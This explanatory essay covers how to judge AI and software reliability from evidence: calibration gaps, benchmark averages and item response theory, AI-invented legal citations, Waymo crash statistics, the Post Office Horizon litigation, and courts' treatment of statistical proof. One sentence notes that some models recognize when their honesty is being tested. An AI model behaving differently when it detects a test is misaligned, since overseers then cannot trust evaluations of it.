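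A model's stated confidence in a particular answer can be a poor guide to whether that answer is correct. Karmakar and Chatterjee tested five models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. The models got 16 to 29 percent of the questions right, and their average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points higher than their accuracy. The measured gap also depended on how the researchers calculated confidence. For Mistral-7B on one task, the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, was 0.891 when they used the probability of the chosen answer among all possible continuations, and 0.066 when they used its probability among the valid answers only. All these models have fewer than 8 billion parameters, and the tasks were multiple choice or classification, so the results may not hold for larger models or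 for open-ended writing.

Averages over subjects can mislead as well. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, measured how evenly 36 models performed across the topics within 19 multiple-choice benchmarks. They grouped the questions by how similar a model's predicted answers to them were, computed its accuracy on each group, and combined the results into a figure that they call HARMONY:

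pᵢ = wᵢ exp(−((aᵢ − μ)/b)²), rescaled so that the pᵢ add up to 1

H = −(Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)/ln k

Here wᵢ is the share of the questions in group i, aᵢ is the model's accuracy on that group, μ is its overall accuracy, k is the number of groups, and b sets how far aᵢ must be from μ to count as a large deviation. H lies between 0 and 1. Suppose 70 percent of a biology benchmark is about microbes, 15 percent about animals and 15 percent about plants. A model that answers 90 percent of the microbe questions and 50 percent of the others correctly scores 78 percent overall, and its H is practically 0. A model that answers 78 percent correctly on each topic has the same overall score and an H of about 0.75, which would be higher if the topics were of equal size. A botanist should clearly prefer the second model, but couldn't tell this from the overall scores.

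To see how much such imbalances matter, the researchers removed questions that were very similar to others. Accuracy stayed fairly stable on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, but often changed significantly on PubMedQA, which is about biomedical research. The procedure removed more from the less even benchmarks, up to half of their questions, so somewhat larger changes would be expected there anyway. HARMONY also depends on how the questions are grouped, and a high value means only that the average represents the parts, not that the benchmark is good.

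In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) analysed 1,000 open models' answers to all 14,042 MMLU questions, about 78 percent of which are outside science, technology, engineering and mathematics. They estimated that a developer who picked 50 models by total score would miss about 22 percent of the 50 best for technical work. The overlap between the two groups is still large, which is unsurprising because the correlation between technical and non-technical ability was 0.965.

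### Predicting the result on a particular question

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for testing people, replaces the single average with a probability for each question. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, used a common version of it:

P(correct) = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is its discrimination. Discrimination is how sharply the probability of success rises with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50 percent chance of answering correctly. If a = 1 and θ = 1, the model has an 88 percent chance on a question of difficulty −1 and a 12 percent chance on one of difficulty 3. If a = 2, the chances are 98 and 2 percent.

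Hofmann and colleagues estimated the difficulty and discrimination of benchmark questions from the results of 102 models. They then tested other models, at various stages of training, by choosing each question to be as informative as possible given the current estimate of the model's ability. On MMLU, this predicted the models' ranking on a related benchmark better than a random sample with fifty times as many questions did.

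The theory usually assumes that a single number captures a model's ability. It also assumes that, once this number is known, success on one question is no evidence about success on another. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) calls these assumptions unidimensionality and local independence. Local independence would fail if, for example, a model misread a passage that several questions depended on.

The evidence is mixed on whether a single ability can account for a model's answers on a benchmark. Paquin and Jain predicted models' answers to MMLU questions better with separate technical and non-technical abilities than with one. Hofmann and colleagues found that statistical models with several dimensions worked worse than those with one dimension per benchmark. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) gives every model and every question a position on a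 shared map, because different questions are easy for different models. For a given model ability and question difficulty, the predicted probability of success is higher when the question is closer to the model.

A question that separates strong models from weak ones in English may not do so when translated into Japanese. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared estimates of this property, called discrimination, for the same mathematics problems in different languages. The average rank correlation between two languages was only 0.10, where 1 would mean that the problems were in the same order in both languages and 0 that the two orders were unrelated.

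The bigger obstacle for someone using an AI system is that nobody has estimated the difficulty of their new question. Paquin and Jain tried to predict the difficulty of MMLU questions from their text, but a small language model that read each question and its answer options accounted for only about 13 percent of the variation. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) reports more encouraging results. It rates how much each task demands of a set of general capabilities and uses the ratings to predict success on individual tasks, including tasks from new benchmarks, where ordinary scores predict poorly. *PredictaBoard* (2025) is a benchmark for programs that make such predictions before a model has seen the prompt. A good program of this kind would let a company send a question to a person when its AI system would probably get it wrong.

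### Document review and generated documents

For more than a decade, courts have trusted measured error rates for technology-assisted review, in which a program sorts the documents in a lawsuit into those that one side must hand over and those that it need not. Lawyers review a sample by hand to estimate the program's recall, the share of the relevant documents that it found, and its precision, the share of its selections that were relevant.

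*From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) argues that this success won't carry over easily to AI systems that write documents. Review software sorts a fixed set of documents, people can establish the right answers for a sample at reasonable cost, and the legal standard is itself a rate, so missing 5 percent of the relevant documents may be acceptable. With generated documents, checking a draft can take as much work as writing it, each draft is unique, and a single invented citation in a filed brief is a different kind of failure from a 5 percent miss rate.

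Document review can tolerate a higher error rate than citations in a legal brief can. If a review program misses 5 percent of 10,000 relevant documents, the other side still gets 9,500. The lowest rate of invented citations that Liu and colleagues found among ChatGPT models was 1.23 percent. At that rate, assuming the errors are independent, a brief with 30 citations has a 31 percent chance of containing at least one invented citation, which could bring sanctions.

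The argument from uniqueness is weaker. Williams writes of generated documents that "Statistical methods do not apply", but every patient is unique too, and doctors still learn from clinical trials. Researchers can draw a sample of drafts and count the errors, and Williams calls for failure rates for each legal task. Document review differs because lawyers draw the sample from the same documents that the parties are arguing about, so the estimated recall describes the review in dispute, while an error rate for generated briefs comes from other briefs.

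Checking a draft reveals some errors more easily than others. Anyone can look up a citation to see whether it exists. But if the draft omits a controlling decision, nothing on the page shows that it is missing, and finding it means doing the research again. General error rates are therefore more useful for omissions, which take a lot of work to find, than for invented citations, which take a few minutes to check. Unfortunately, the rates that researchers have published are mostly for errors that a reader can see.

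### When a score carries over to use

The American Bar Association's ethics opinion on generative AI allows a lawyer to check a tool's output less if earlier testing of the tool gives a "reasonable basis for relying on its results". Whether a benchmark score provides such a basis depends on how closely the test matched the lawyer's use of the tool.

The version tested should be the same as the version in use. Successive ChatGPT models differed greatly in how often they invented citations, and Williams adds that performance often changes even within a named version. Reports of a score should therefore include the test date as well as the model name.

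The configuration should be the same too. In the October study, the researchers turned on "thinking" mode, which makes a model reason at length before answering, in six Qwen3 models. Average accuracy on MMLU fell by only 3.0 points, but 25 percent of the questions became more accessible, 32 percent became less accessible, and the share that the models answered correctly in every wording fell by 10.9 points. On GSM8K's arithmetic problems, the same change made all six models more reliable, so even the direction of the effect can differ between benchmarks.

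An AI agent's benchmark score also depends on its scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and manages its steps. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) analysed 29,923 results from 54 models and 13 scaffolds on nine benchmarks. Some models work better with some scaffolds than with others, and these differences vary by benchmark, so changing the scaffold can change the models' ranking even if their average performance stays the same. Adding tasks to a benchmark makes the score more precise for the scaffold the evaluators used, but it doesn't remove the uncertainty about how the model will perform in the buyer's scaffold, which may be different.

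The tasks tested should be similar to those the system will be used for. Williams describes a lawyer who has often used a tool to summarize short documents and then has it draft arguments from many long ones, or who uses a tool tuned to one state's law for a filing in another. These tasks may look alike to the lawyer but differ for the tool. Majumdar (2026) argues in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* that the best achievable reliability differs by task, because some prompts do not contain enough information to determine the right output. A complete specification can settle whether code is correct, while a request for a poem leaves much to taste. A mathematics score therefore gives little idea of how good a model can be at writing. Tests of honesty raise a further difficulty because some models can recognize that they are being tested.

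Finally, a score partly measures memory if the test questions leaked into the model's training data. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* (2026) reports that in July 2026 NIST announced an evaluation program that keeps its datasets away from model developers for this reason. When a dataset is public, testing models on reworded questions gives a hint of leakage. In the July study, all 13 models did worse on reworded GSM8K problems than on the originals, by 3.3 to 6.4 points on average. The models could have seen the originals in training, or the rewordings could have been slightly less clear.

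Hardly any use meets all these conditions exactly, but a weak predictor is still evidence, and the studies that criticize benchmark scores support this. GPT-4.1 scored 94.0 percent on the original GSM8K problems and Qwen-3 0.6B scored 62.7 percent, a gap of 31.3 points. Averaged over the rewordings, they scored 89.7 and 58.3 percent, a gap of 31.4. Both original scores were about four points too high, but anyone using them to compare the two models would have picked the better one and judged the gap correctly. In the October study, too, ranking the models by benchmark accuracy gave almost the same order as ranking them by average accessibility. Scores are much less useful for choosing between models that are 2 points apart.

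The beta-binomial model can be used to calculate how much weight a benchmark score should get when the benchmark differs from the buyer's own tasks. Suppose a system got 80 percent of 1,000 benchmark questions right, and a buyer judges that its accuracy on the buyer's tasks will typically differ from that by about 10 percentage points. Then a + b = 0.8 × 0.2/0.1² − 1 = 15, so the benchmark counts as much as 15 tests on the buyer's tasks, 12 of them successful. If the buyer runs 30 such tests and the system passes 18, its estimated accuracy on those tasks becomes (12 + 18)/(15 + 30), or 67 percent. A buyer whose tasks closely resembled the benchmark might expect a typical difference of only 3 points. The same 1,000 questions would then count as about 177 tests, and the estimate after the same 30 results would be 77 percent.

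## What do incident counts and a good service record show?

A benchmark score usually comes with the number of questions the system was asked. Records of failures in real use often don't include how many times the system was used, and a long record without failures may only mean that few people were checking. These records are still evidence, but their weight depends on how many chances the system had to fail and how likely anyone was to notice when it did.

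### Counts without a denominator

By 23 November 2026, Damien Charlotin's database of court decisions about hallucinated material held 2,334 cases, as Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, reported. To turn that total into an error rate, one would need two other numbers, because

recorded cases = filings written with AI × share with hallucinated material × share of those that reach the database

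Suppose, using invented figures, that people had written 2 million filings with AI and half of the bad ones had reached the database. That would mean 4,668 bad filings, or 0.23 percent of the total. If people had written only 100,000 filings and one bad filing in ten had reached the database, 23 percent would be bad. The same count is compatible with error rates 100 times apart. Charlotin told Robert that there aren't "that many cases, all things considered", a judgement that depends on the unknown total number of filings as much as on the count.

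The database also leaves out false citations that no court noticed. Charlotin, in *AI Hallucination Cases*, describes the full set of them as "necessarily wider".

A trend is safer to interpret than a total only if the unknown factors stay constant. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, and largely credits better AI models and tools for the decline. But a Canadian database run by Courtready.ca has been growing faster, with 104 decisions in 2025 and 146 between January and 24 September 2026, according to Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026). One series compares quarters and the other compares years, so both trends may be real. Canadians have access to the same improved models, though, so the number of people drafting with AI, or how carefully courts check, has probably changed too.

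Recent quarters may also be incomplete. Charlotin's total rose by 879 between 17 May and 23 November, but the quarterly figures account for only about 710 of those cases, assuming cases are spread evenly within each quarter. Some of the rest were probably older decisions that he found late, and if so, the latest quarters will grow too. Decisions also come months after the filings they discuss. Howe filed the *Farris* brief in October 2025 and the court ruled on it in 2026, so a falling count in late 2026 partly reflects models that people used a year earlier.

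Counts also can't show which group of users errs most often. The barrister Matthew Lee's collection of British cases reached 100 entries in October. About 64 percent involve people without a lawyer and 18 percent involve lawyers or law firms, but Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, warns that these shares do not establish comparative error rates. Nobody knows how many AI-drafted documents each group filed.

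A single confirmed case proves that a kind of failure can happen, and individual entries can show how a failure came about. A total of confirmed cases is a minimum for the true number. Lee's total is not quite a minimum, because it includes suspected and disputed cases.

### Crashes per million miles

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, publishes the number of miles its cars drive without a human driver, so readers can calculate its rate of incidents per mile.

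A crash count can look alarming even when many of the crashes are minor. US regulators require companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles, and Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) puts Waymo's total at 797 in six months. The regulators count any physical contact with a vehicle, a person or property as a crash. In 41 percent of the vehicle collisions that Waymo has reported, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, the impact changed a vehicle's speed by less than one mile per hour.

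By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with Waymo's benchmark of 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is 82 percent lower, or about 841 fewer crashes. The average covers very different situations. The reduction was 96 percent for injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48 percent for rear-end injury crashes.

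A study of crashes from 2021 to 2024 by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group funded by insurers, shows how much work it takes to calculate a fair crash rate. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the researchers removed duplicate reports and incidents that were not really crashes, which left 736. They judged that a typical driver would have reported only 22 percent of these to the police. Waymo accounted for 89 of the remaining crashes, but 25 of those happened while a human was supervising the car. The 50 million miles in the denominator were driverless, so the correct numerator was 64, which gives 1.28 crashes per million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the corresponding human rate as 4.06.

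Two other robotaxi companies, Cruise and Zoox, had 50 and 10 crashes in the same data. Neither published its mileage, so we can't tell whether Zoox was safer than Waymo or just drove less.

Under-reporting can distort a comparison even when both sides have denominators. Waymo's sensors detect minor contacts, and the company risks penalties if it doesn't report them, whereas human drivers fail to report about a third of injury crashes to the police. Waymo raises its human benchmark for injury crashes to allow for this. If it does so by dividing the reported rate by 0.68, the uncorrected benchmark is about 2.56, and using it would make the difference 74 percent instead of 82. The correction is far too small to explain Waymo's advantage.

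Critics quoted by Infobae object that Waymo compares new cars with expensive sensors to all human driving, including old cars and distracted drivers, so the result may mostly reflect automatic emergency braking. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims, conducted with the insurer Swiss Re, that also compared its cars with human-driven ones from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo's cars had 90 percent fewer bodily injury claims than those newer cars and 92 percent fewer than human-driven cars in general. This answers the objection about old cars well, but not the one about distracted drivers. Someone who never drives drunk or tired can't tell from these figures how Waymo compares with their own driving.

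### When there have been no failures

Sometimes the record contains no failures at all. If a system fails with probability p on each of n independent trials, the probability of no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with the clean record:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ln(1 − p) = −2.996, and p ≈ 3/n when p is small

If a system has no failures in n trials, the 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, the bound is about 1 percent. After 20, the rule gives 15 percent, and the exact bound is 13.9 percent.

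Crash rates are measured per mile rather than per trial. Waymo reports no serious-injury crashes in three of its five cities. The table compares the upper bound on Waymo's rate of these crashes with the human benchmark. The last column gives the probability that a fleet with the benchmark crash rate would have had none over the same distance.

| City | Driverless miles | Upper bound per million miles | Human benchmark per million miles | Chance of no crashes at the human rate |
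|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.045 | 0.15 | 0.004% |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 | 2.8% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 | 15% |

All three records are perfect, but some are much stronger evidence than others. The Los Angeles record makes it nearly certain that Waymo's cars are involved in fewer serious crashes than human drivers are. The Atlanta record alone does not rule out that they are involved in more. Waymo's record in other cities makes that unlikely, but only by inference. Waymo says it has not yet driven enough miles to detect a statistically significant difference in deaths.

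The rule assumes that people would notice any failure. If they notice only a share q of failures, the bound becomes 3/(qn). Suppose a law firm has filed 300 briefs drafted with AI and nobody has complained. The share of briefs containing a false citation is probably below 1 percent if opponents and judges would catch every one, but it could be as high as 10 percent if they would catch only one in ten. Waymo's zero counts are also slightly provisional, because the company confirms serious injuries from police reports and records a case as "unknown" when it can't get the report in time.

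The rule also assumes that the system stays the same. Waymo's figures combine every software release since its driverless service began. Waymo argues that splitting the miles would leave too few for each release, and notes that safety researchers often group even different manufacturers' systems. Combining releases is reasonable for estimating the technology's overall effect. But if a new release had driven a million miles without an injury crash, its own record would give an upper bound of 3 injury crashes per million miles, not far below the human benchmark of 3.77. The rest of the evidence for the new release would come from its predecessors and from the separate tests that Waymo runs before approving it.

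### The Post Office's calculation

A good service record was central to the defence of Horizon, the accounting software that the British Post Office introduced in its branches in 2000 and that Fujitsu ran. Independent contractors called subpostmasters run many of the branches. Their contracts required them to pay the difference whenever a branch held less cash or stock than Horizon calculated. Hundreds of subpostmasters said that Horizon itself had caused these shortfalls, while the Post Office blamed carelessness or crime. Nearly 600 of them sued in *Bates v Post Office*. After the trial about the software, the High Court judge Fraser (2019) gave his ruling in *Judgment (No.6) “Horizon Issues”*.

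One of the questions was whether Horizon was "extremely unlikely to be the cause of shortfalls in branches". The Post Office's expert, Robert Worden, was an IT consultant with a doctorate in theoretical physics. His argument went as follows:

1. There were on average 13,560 branches over 19 years. Each produced accounts monthly, so Horizon had produced 13,560 × 12 × 19 = 3,091,680 sets of accounts, or about 3 million.
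2. The claimants' branches were smaller than average, with about 165 customer transactions a day compared with 439. They had only 0.37 times as many chances to meet a bug, which is equivalent to raising the 3 million to about 8 million.
3. Suppose a bug had occurred 16 times and cost about £1,000 each time, like a known fault called the Suspense Account bug. The chance that it affected a particular claimant's branch in a particular month was 16 in 8 million, or 2 in a million.
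4. For the chance of such a loss to reach one in ten, Horizon would have to contain 50,000 bugs of this kind, because 50,000 × 16/8,000,000 = 0.1.

Worden said that no commercial system could go live with 50,000 serious bugs, and that a system with that many certainly could not have had Horizon's "good in-service record over 18 years". The experts had found only a handful of bugs on this scale, so he concluded that the claimants could not credibly blame Horizon.

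Fraser called the method "wholly flawed", partly because it treated bugs as if they struck branches at random. The Dalmellington bug seems to have affected only outreach branches, a small part of the network. Another fault affected foreign currency transactions, so it could not affect a branch that handled no foreign currency. The Post Office's barrister had compared bugs to lightning, which hits very few people. The claimants' expert, Jason Coyne, replied that it would be very unusual for lightning to hit one person five times, as the Dalmellington bug had apparently hit one branch.

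The number 16 was also doubtful, because it was right only if people had found every occurrence. Coyne estimated that the Suspense Account bug might have occurred as many as 40 times. The Dalmellington bug had probably been in the system for five years before anyone found it in 2015. Fujitsu also kept a log of known errors, and the Post Office disclosed about 5,000 of the entries only after the hearings had ended.

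Fraser found the appeal to a good service record circular, since the trial was meant to find out what Horizon's record was. There was evidence that it was not good. Fujitsu said staff had to intervene manually in more than 10,000 transactions a week, and Coyne, who had designed banking systems, said he had never seen a need for that. Horizon had also changed repeatedly during the 18 years. Release S30 introduced a fault that counted reversed transactions twice, and in 2010 Fujitsu replaced nearly all the branch software. The years before a change are weak evidence about faults the change introduced.

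The most important flaw would have remained even if the 16 had been exact and bugs had occurred at random. Worden calculated the probability that a bug would affect a randomly chosen branch in a randomly chosen month, but the claimants were not a random sample of subpostmasters. They said that bugs had affected their accounts, and the Post Office's own case was that they had real shortfalls to repay.

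### Comparing the possible causes

Once there is a shortfall, the probability that a bug caused it depends on how often bugs cause such shortfalls compared with everything else that does. Let b, t and m be the rates at which bugs, theft and mistakes cause a shortfall of about £1,000, and suppose there are no other causes. Then

P(bug, given a shortfall) = b/(b + t + m)

The rates in this table are invented. The rate for bugs is what ten bugs on Worden's scale would produce.

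| Cause of the shortfall | Per million monthly accounts (invented) | Share of shortfalls |
|---|---|---|
| Bug in Horizon | 20 | 20% |
| Theft | 20 | 20% |
| Mistake in the branch | 60 | 60% |

Worden's method gives a probability of 20 in a million for a bug, 20 in a million for theft, and 60 in a million for a mistake. These small numbers can't be a reason to reject all three explanations, because everyone agrees that the shortfall occurred. Comparing the three puts the probability that a bug caused the shortfall at 20 out of 100, or 20 percent, which is 10,000 times Worden's figure.

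The number of bugs needed falls just as sharply. If theft and mistakes together cause 80 shortfalls per million, bugs would have to cause about 9 per million to account for a tenth of the total. If each bug caused 2 per million, five would be enough, instead of 50,000. By the time of the trial, the experts had agreed that there was strong evidence of 12 to 29 bugs that caused lasting discrepancies, though not all were on the scale of the Suspense Account bug.

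The correct method might not have favoured the subpostmasters. If mistakes caused 2,000 shortfalls per million accounts, the same bugs would explain only about 1 percent of all shortfalls. The Post Office needed to show that theft and mistakes were much more common than bugs, and Worden's calculation contained no figure for either.

Details of the particular shortfall could then change the probability much more. Suppose that, soon after the S30 release, a branch's shortfall exactly matched the value of a transaction that the subpostmaster had reversed. Assume, again with invented numbers, that half of the shortfalls caused by bugs in that period had such a match, but only one in 100 of the others did. The likelihood ratio is 50. Multiplying the prior odds of a bug, 20 to 80, by 50 gives 12.5 to 1, a probability of about 93 percent. Horizon's transaction records could help to check for such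 a match, unlike a count of all 3 million accounts.

Fraser's approach was similar. For a disputed account, he would consider what the branch had done in that period, the evidence for and against a bug, and the likely cause of the discrepancy. He added that the answer does not depend on whether millions of other accounts were free of the same bug. That is slightly overstated, because a bug that occurs every week is a more likely explanation than one that has occurred once in 18 years. He made a stronger point when he observed that the information needed for a sound calculation, such as the total number of bugs and how often each had occurred, was not available.

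Similarly, if a driverless Waymo car and a human-driven car have collided, the probability that the Waymo car was to blame depends on how often each kind of driver causes such collisions. Waymo's low rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles does not make it improbable that its car was to blame, because the collision has already happened. Nor does the rate directly measure how often Waymo cars cause collisions, since it includes crashes regardless of fault.

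### Can complaining cause a bug?

In cross-examination, Worden defended treating the claimants as typical branches. He said they had selected themselves years after their shortfalls, so their selection could not have caused Horizon "to rain bugs on them".

Evidence does not have to cause what it is evidence for, so a complaint can be evidence of a bug even though, as Worden rightly said, it cannot cause one. Dawson, a retired mathematician, gives the example of two tossed coins in *This guy should never be let near a witness-box again*. The probability that both show heads is 25 percent. If someone looks at the first coin and reports a head, the probability rises to 50 percent, although looking at a coin doesn't change it. Dawson also compares Worden's argument with telling a murder jury that the defendant is almost certainly innocent because the annual homicide rate is only 1 in 100,000.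 That figure applies to someone chosen at random, and prosecutors don't choose defendants at random.

Worden's further reason for ignoring the selection was that he shouldn't assume the claimants were right about the cause of their losses. That is a fair concern, and the invented figures can show how much it matters. Suppose one in ten subpostmasters with a shortfall from a bug joined the lawsuit. Suppose the same share of those who had made a mistake joined, since they wouldn't know the cause either, but only one in 50 thieves did. Per million accounts, this gives 2 claimants affected by bugs, 6 by mistakes and 0.4 by theft, so the probability of a bug is 2/8.4, or 24 percent. If thieves were as likely to join as everyone else, joining would not be evidence of a bug, and the probability would stay at 20 percent.

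So Worden's figure would be wrong even if the claimants' belief that Horizon was at fault were disregarded entirely. Almost all of the increase from 20 in a million comes from the fact that they had shortfalls, which the Post Office could not dispute while demanding that they pay.

The claimants selected themselves, which limits what their losses show about other branches. According to Dawson, Worden also argued that if bugs had hit the whole network as hard as the claimants said they had been hit, the Post Office's helpline would have been overwhelmed. But the claimants' case didn't require bugs to be that severe everywhere, because a fault can be serious for a few hundred branches and absent from thousands of others. Similarly, the cases in Charlotin's database don't imply that most AI-drafted filings contain invented citations.

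### Other incidents in American courts

People who sue over a defective product in the United States often want to tell the jury about other accidents involving the same product. Courts generally admit this evidence only if the other accidents were substantially similar to the one in the case. This rule limits the reference class problem because the parties must show that the incidents belong together before anyone counts them.

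In a lawsuit against Tesla, a court applied the rule to Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that steers and controls speed but requires the driver to stay alert. In 2019, George McGee's Tesla ran through a stop sign at a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked car at about 60 miles per hour. The crash killed Naibel Benavides, who was standing beside the parked car, and severely injured her friend Dillon Angulo, as Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* recounts.

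The plaintiffs argued that earlier crashes showed both that Autopilot was defective and that Tesla knew of the danger. Tesla replied that the drivers had acted differently in those crashes and that the details did not match. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, the judge at first lacked the information to determine whether the accidents were substantially similar, so she asked the parties for more detail. On 13 July 2025, the day before the trial began, the court's *Order on Admissibility of Other Accidents* (2025) admitted evidence of three crashes and excluded the rest. The jury was left to decide how the remaining differences between those three and the Key Largo crash affected the weight of the evidence.

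The plaintiffs also tried to introduce evidence of 18 more accidents that Tesla had acknowledged, and federal crash investigators' findings about other accidents. The court ruled that federal law bars the investigators' reports from civil lawsuits, including their factual sections. Some of the best specific evidence about how the earlier crashes happened was therefore excluded for a reason unrelated to its quality.

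Three crashes don't yield a crash rate, but a rate isn't needed to prove what a company knew. In one lawsuit against Tesla, the plaintiffs argued in part that, after so many fatal crashes, the company should have made it impossible to activate Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for. Marquette Law School's *Yet Another Fatal “Autopilot” Crash* (2026) reports that the jury awarded $200 million in punitive damages and that Tesla then settled a series of other cases. The lack of a rate matters more for the claim that Autopilot was more dangerous than it should have been, because a widely used system will be involved in some fatal crashes even if it is safer than the alternative.

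Similarity is a matter of degree, and courts can admit long lists of other incidents. In January 2025, a federal judge in Georgia let the plaintiffs in a trial over a fatal Ford rollover use 50 of the 110 other incidents they had proposed (Curley, 2025, *Ford Fails To Block Evidence Of Other Crashes In Death Trial*). An entry in a general AI incident list would often fail a similarity test. A plaintiff who wanted to use the entry on Howe's brief against the maker of a different legal assistant would have to show that the two tools' errors arose in a similar way. The plaintiff would need facts about how CoCounsel produced the false quotations, such as the prompts and the documents it retrieved.

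## Do courts reject bare statistics about individual cases?

The similarity rule determines whether a jury may hear about other incidents, but not whether a figure drawn from other cases can win a lawsuit without other evidence. Legal scholars call such a figure naked statistical evidence. *Against the Alleged Insufficiency of Statistical Evidence* (Krauss 2020) describes a consensus among legal scholars and philosophers that it should not be enough for a verdict, and argues against that consensus. Many scholars also believe that courts already refuse to base verdicts on such evidence alone, and they usually cite a decision in a case about a bus.

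### What *Smith v. Rapid Transit* decided

At about one in the morning on 6 February 1941, a woman named Smith was driving along Main Street in Winthrop, Massachusetts, when a bus coming towards her at about 40 miles per hour forced her to the right and she hit a parked car. She could describe the bus only as a "great big, long, wide affair". She sued Rapid Transit, the only company with a franchise to run a bus line on that street. The bus had come from the direction of Winthrop Highlands, and Rapid Transit's timetable had a bus leaving there at 12:45 for a half-hour trip.

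The trial judge directed a verdict for the company, considering the evidence too weak for any reasonable jury to find for Smith. In January 1945 the state's highest court agreed. Spalding (1945), in *Smith v. Rapid Transit Inc*, wrote that a private or chartered bus could also have used the street, so the ownership of the bus was "a matter of conjecture". Perhaps the mathematical chances somewhat favoured Smith, but "This was not enough." The jury needed grounds for actually believing the claim. Spalding took two examples from an earlier decision. If coloured cars made this year outnumber black ones, that does not justify finding that an undescribed new car is coloured. Nor can a court conclude that a particular man died of something other than cancer just because most men do.

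The ruling was about whether the evidence was sufficient. Nobody had excluded the franchise or the timetable, and the court did not call them irrelevant. Smith had not offered a statistic, and nobody had counted the buses on Main Street at night. The "mathematical chances" were the court's own description of what the franchise and the timetable implied.

Lennings (2020), in *Statistics in Adjudicative Fact-Finding*, reads the decision narrowly, as requiring a claim to be more likely than not, rather than just more likely than each alternative. If Rapid Transit had owned 40 percent of the buses that might have been there and two rivals 30 percent each, it would have been the most likely owner, but the bus would probably have belonged to someone else. Spalding's illustrations do not fit this reading well. Most men do not die of cancer, so the court apparently refused to rest a finding on a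 majority alone.

### Blue buses and gatecrashers

Scholars have simplified Smith's case into a puzzle. In the version Laurence Tribe of Harvard Law School discussed in 1971, a blue bus injures someone, and the only evidence about its owner is that the defendant operates 80 percent of the town's blue buses. The civil standard of proof seems to require only a probability above 50 percent, yet most scholars think the plaintiff should lose.

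The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo where 499 of the 1,000 people in the seats had paid. The organizers issued no tickets, and nobody can say who climbed over the fence. If they sue one spectator for the price of admission, the probability that this person did not pay is 0.501. Cohen thought it would be manifestly unjust for the spectator to lose. The organizers could sue everyone else on the same evidence, and if they won every time, they would have collected 1,499 admission fees for 1,000 seats.

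Lennings replies that a spectator could defeat the claim just by testifying that they paid. If someone who paid is twice as likely to give believable testimony of this kind as someone who climbed the fence, such testimony lowers the odds of gatecrashing from 501/499 to about half that, or a probability of 33 percent. If the spectator does not answer, Lennings thinks a finding for the organizers would resemble the default judgments that courts routinely enter when people sued for debts do not respond. On this view, the puzzle arises mostly because the defendant is not allowed to speak.

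### The argument that American law has no such rule

Allen and Smiciklas (2022), in *The Law's Aversion to Naked Statistics and Other Mistakes*, argue that American courts have no general aversion to statistics, and that even naked statistics can support a verdict if they are reliable. They regard *Smith* as a minor case about poor evidence. The relevant population was every vehicle that a driver might take for a bus at night, and nobody knew what share of them belonged to Rapid Transit.

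They explain other famous rejections in the same way. Niall (2025), in *Lessons in Mathematics*, an address by the chief justice of Victoria, Australia, retells the best known, *People v. Collins*. Witnesses to a robbery in California had described a blonde woman with a ponytail and a black man with a beard and a moustache in a yellow car. The prosecutor asked a mathematics teacher to assume a frequency for each feature and multiply:

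1/10 × 1/4 × 1/10 × 1/3 × 1/10 × 1/1,000 = 1/12,000,000

The last factor was for an interracial couple in a car. In 1968 the state's supreme court overturned the conviction. The prosecutor had no evidence for any of the six figures, and the features were not independent, since many men with beards also have moustaches. Even a correct product would have shown how rare such couples were, not how likely this couple was to be guilty. But the court saw "no inherent incompatibility" between law and mathematics. Allen and Smiciklas report that courts in other states cite *Collins* almost exclusively for the need to use reliable data and present them carefully.

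The sentencing of the heroin smuggler Charles Shonubi looks like a clearer rejection, because an appeals court twice reversed a sentence based on a statistical estimate of how much heroin he had carried. Allen and Smiciklas answer that the court was interpreting the federal sentencing guidelines to require specific evidence of quantity. In 2008 the same court called its earlier remarks on specific evidence "merely dictum", meaning they did not bind later judges.

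They also list decisions in which general evidence was enough for a jury to find a fact, including these criminal cases.

| Decision | General evidence | What a jury could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| *Turner*, US Supreme Court, 1970 | The vast majority of heroin in the United States is imported | The heroin in this case was smuggled |
| *Metallo*, federal appeals court, 1990 | An airline's usual business practice | Someone had used the mail, as the crime of mail fraud requires |
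| *Derr*, Maryland, 2013 | Testimony about a DNA match | The defendant was the attacker |
| *Joyner*, Massachusetts, 2014 | Fingerprint identification, which the court called "necessarily probabilistic" | The defendant committed the crime |

The *Joyner* decision came from the same court as *Smith*.

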